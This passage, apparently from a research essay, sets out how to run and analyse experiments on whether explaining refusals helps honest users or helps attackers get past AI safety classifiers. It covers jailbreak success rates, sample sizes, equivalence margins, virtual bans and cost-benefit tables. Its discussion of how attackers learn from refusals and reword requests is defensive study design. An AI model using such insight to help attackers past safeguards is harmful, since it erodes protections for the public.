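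Automated attackers cost little to run, but 1,100 runs of one model mostly give a precise result for that model. Testing several models, with and without a memory of earlier attempts, would give better evidence about automated attacks in general. Some novices should also have an AI assistant to interpret the refusals, since real novices may use one too.

Paying participants a large reward for success attracts serious effort, but it also keeps people going who would normally have given up, and explanations may help those people most. One solution is to pay everyone for a full session, add a modest bonus for success, and let people leave early without losing the basic payment. Researchers can then record when each person leaves.

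### What to count

An attack success rate means little without a limit on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score came from sampling 392 answers per request, and the second from sampling only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

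In the earlier example of an explanation that doubles this 1% chance, a limit of 392 attempts would hide the benefit to attackers. Nearly all of them would succeed with or without explanations, although explanations would reduce the average number of attempts needed from 100 to 50. The researchers should therefore set a realistic limit in advance and record how many attempts and how much time each attacker needs for a first success.

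Averaging the number of attempts over only the successful attackers can be misleading. Suppose 20 out of 100 attackers get past bare refusals, after 10 attempts on average. With explanations, the same 20 need only 6 attempts, and another 20 who would have failed succeed after 30. The average rises to 18, which makes it look as if explanations slowed attackers down. A curve showing the share of all attackers who have succeeded after each attempt avoids this mistake.

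Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used curves like this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants used a harmless virus in tasks that model how someone might build a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the value of AI help rather than the effect of refusals.

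Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the three core tasks. But the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Recording only final success would have missed these differences. The equivalent in the simulated hotel would be to record when each attacker learns the right command, its format and its place in the sequence.

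Closing attackers' accounts during the experiment would limit the data on how they learn. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead telling testers when the provider would have banned them and adding a time penalty. The penalty is based on a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get a new account. The number of these virtual bans is also a useful outcome, because an explanation that reduces the attempts an attacker needs may also reduce how often they are banned.

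For honest participants, the main outcome is recovery after a refusal. Pfister and colleagues measure the share of honest sessions with no blocked requests. That works for comparing defences, but it counts a session as a failure even if the participant reworded the refused request and got the answer. The hotel experiment should record whether refused participants finish the repair test, how long they take, and whether they end up with a sequence that doesn't work.

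### Learning and sharing

If attackers start afresh on every attempt, the experiment can't show what they learn from one refusal and use in the next attempt. They should therefore keep their notes and work through several rooms in a row. The results would then show, for example, whether an explanation that saves ten attempts on the first room still saves ten on the fifth or no longer saves any.

Attackers also learn from each other. Clymer and colleagues assume in their main risk model that attempts are independent, but they also simulate what happens when someone releases a jailbreak that works for everyone. An experiment can test the effect of sharing by putting some attackers in teams with a common notebook. Everyone in a team needs to get the same kind of message, or teammates could pass explanations to people who are supposed to see only bare refusals.

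An experiment on teams needs more people than one on individuals, because teammates' results tend to be alike and each extra member adds less information. With teams of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates' results, it needs 45% more people.

### How many people it takes

Suppose 20% of attackers succeed against bare refusals, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 25%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual formula for the number of people per group is

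n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,100.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 80% power. Testing four kinds of message would need about 4,400 attackers, or 1,100 per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter false-alarm risk of 0.5% for new claims, which raises the number to about 1,850 per group.

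Testing whether explanations help novices more than experts takes about four times as many people as testing for a simple difference, according to the same guidelines. Comparing bare refusals with one kind of explanation takes 2,200 people, so detecting a 5-point gap between the explanation's effect on novices and its effect on experts would take about 8,800.

Few trials are this large. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists about trials that test how access to AI changes what people can do. The 16 trials discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 people in two equal groups, researchers could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if it reached about 44%. The password game shows that thousands of people will attack a harmless target for fun, but finding enough skilled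 testers would still be hard.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have been enough. But so few succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A larger pilot might have shown that the tasks were too hard. In the hotel experiment, the researchers could adjust the locks after a pilot so that roughly 20% of attackers get past bare refusals.

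Some researchers doubt that such trials should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for a single yes-or-no result. Transcripts from the hotel experiment would help, because they could show whether attackers used the explanations or just tried harder. But the dispute over refusals is partly about how many more attackers succeed, which descriptions can't measure.

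### When "no difference" is a finding

Suppose a smaller trial has 200 attackers per group, and 40 (20%) succeed with bare refusals while 46 (23%) succeed with explanations. The difference is not statistically significant, but the provider can't conclude from this that explanations give attackers no advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 5-point decrease to an 11-point increase, so the trial was too small to rule out a serious effect.

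The trial by Hong and colleagues has the same limitation. Its main result is compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers acknowledge that low completion rates make it less informative.

In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend an equivalence test for such cases. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They then test whether the true difference could exceed the margin in either direction. If they can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they can call the two groups equivalent. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. In the small trial, that interval runs from about −4 to +10 points, so the test doesn't show equivalence with a margin of 5 points.

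Researchers must choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because afterwards they could always pick one wide enough to call the effect negligible. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases the margin on the smallest effect anyone would care about. For refusal explanations, that depends on how much damage each extra successful attack would do. The provider may care only about the upper limit, since nobody would object if explanations made attacks fail more often.

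If 20% of attackers succeed with or without an explanation, showing equivalence within 5 percentage points takes about 1,100 people per group at 80% power. A margin of 2 points takes about 6,900.

### Weighing recoveries against attacks

Once a provider has both results, it can compare the benefit with the harm. An explanation is worth giving if

added recoveries × value of each > added attack successes × harm of each.

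The provider has to use the numbers of honest users and attackers it actually refuses, not the numbers in the experiment. Honest users can far outnumber attackers, as in the earlier base-rate example. Suppose a safeguard refuses 10,000 honest users and 1,000 attackers in a month, and each recovery is worth $20. Compared with bare refusals, naming the policy area adds 300 recoveries and one successful attack. Naming the specific element adds 2,000 recoveries and 50 successful attacks, and suggesting an alternative adds 1,500 recoveries and 10 successful attacks. The table shows the net benefit of each message.

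| Harm per extra attack | Policy area | Specific element | Suggested alternative | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5,900 | $35,000 | $29,000 | Specific element |
| $500 | $5,500 | $15,000 | $25,000 | Suggested alternative |
| $4,000 | $2,000 | −$160,000 | −$10,000 | Policy area |
| $10,000 | −$4,000 | −$460,000 | −$70,000 | Bare refusal |

These numbers are invented, but they show that any of the four messages can be the right one. A provider may need to explain refusals differently in different subject areas even if the experiment finds the same effects in all of them.

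Only the added harm counts, as in the earlier formula for attackers who can switch to another model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly define harmful capability uplift as the increase beyond what conventional tools already allow.

The rule also has to count the hours that explanations save attackers. Clymer and colleagues describe a way to estimate harm from hours. Experts estimate how many people a year would attempt something, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would do. Tests of the safeguard show how many hours it adds, and with those hours some attempts would take longer than people are willing to spend. Time plays much the same role here as skill did in the threshold model. A provider could run the calculation once with the hours for bare refusals and once with the hours for explanations, and the difference would be the expected harm of explaining.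 Clymer and colleagues warn that this is a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

Other methods combine safety and usefulness in one weighted score. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, because it tests only severe harms. Pfister and colleagues use the formula (1 − λ) × security + λ × utility and let the developer choose λ. If security is the share of attackers who fail and utility is the share of honest users who succeed, the numbers in the example imply a λ of about 0.29 when an attack does $500 of harm, and 0.02 when it does $10,000. A developer who picks λ directly is making an assumption about the number of attackers and the damage they do, perhaps without realising it.

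### Rare catastrophes

A very small chance of a disaster can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose one in every 100,000 extra successes causes $10 billion of damage. That adds $100,000 to the average harm of each extra success, and a bare refusal becomes the best choice by a wide margin. If the chance is one in 10 million, it adds only $1,000 to the ordinary harm of $500, and suggesting an alternative is best again.

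No experiment on refusal messages can distinguish those two probabilities or show that explanations are safe enough in the more dangerous case. In the example, suggesting an alternative brings $30,000 of benefit, which offsets only 0.3 extra successes at $100,000 each. Among 1,000 attackers, that is a 0.03 percentage point increase in the success rate, and showing equivalence within that margin would take about 30 million people per group.

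For subjects such as biological weapons, the decision depends mainly on experts' estimates of rare events. The experiment is more useful where harm is frequent and limited, as with most fraud and ordinary hacking.

### Experiments on real users

A provider could also assign messages at random to the people it refuses in its own product. These people have real motives, and there are enough of them to detect small differences. But the provider doesn't know who is honest, so it can't tell whether a refusal followed by a rewording and an answer is an honest user's recovery or a successful attack. If explanations raised the share of refused users who later got an answer from 30% to 40%, the provider in the example would see 1,100 more answers. It couldn't tell from its logs whether ten or 500 of those went to attackers.

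Ban counts can mislead. If explanations let attackers succeed in fewer attempts, fewer attackers will be banned, and the service may look safer when it has become less safe. People who leave are just as hard to classify. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a visible refusal may prompt determined users to look for another route, so an attacker who leaves after a refusal may have succeeded with another model.

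The provider can learn more from people whose intent it knows. It could pay testers to attack the live service from ordinary accounts, and measure recovery among security professionals it has approved. But approved professionals aren't typical honest users, and the hotel administrator would be in neither group. Reviewers could also read a random sample of conversations without knowing which message each person got, and estimate how many were attacks.

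Attackers with several accounts would bias an experiment that randomly assigns messages by account. If each account has a one in four chance of getting specific explanations, someone with ten accounts has a 94% chance of getting them on at least one. That person can then use what they learn on all the others, so attackers' accounts in the bare-refusal group will do better than they otherwise would, and the measured difference between the groups will shrink. Assigning messages by organisation or payment method would reduce the problem but not remove it.

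Models also change during a study. Two new models came out during the trial by Hong and colleagues, and the AI group got access to both. In a test of refusal messages, a provider can avoid favouring one message by updating the model for every group at the same time. But if the update changes what the classifier blocks, it may be wrong to pool results from before and after it.

It would also be unethical for a provider to test explanations on the public if it suspects they help people build weapons. Live experiments are easier to justify on topics where the provider would be comfortable giving any of the four messages permanently.

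### Who could publish the results

Only a provider can run the live experiment, and it has an interest in the result because an unfavourable finding could embarrass it and a detailed one could help attackers. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

A university could run the simulated hotel on an open-weight model without a provider's permission, and publish almost everything, including the messages and transcripts. Pfister and colleagues released their players' attacks as a public dataset. Results from a real classifier would need more care, because a list of explanations and the rewordings that followed would show attackers how to get past it. The researchers could publish the success rates, margins and methods, and keep the requests private.

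Hong and colleagues' trial is a model for studies with sensitive results. They registered the trial publicly before it began, and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. The people assessing the samples didn't know either. A board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks of publishing the results and approved publication. Two funders, one of them the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board but no authority over the trial's design.

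An experiment on refusals could blind its participants, since they needn't know that other messages exist. In the biology trial, everyone knew whether they had access to AI. An outside team could hold the list of who got which message and commit in advance to publishing the main result, whichever side it favours. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models.
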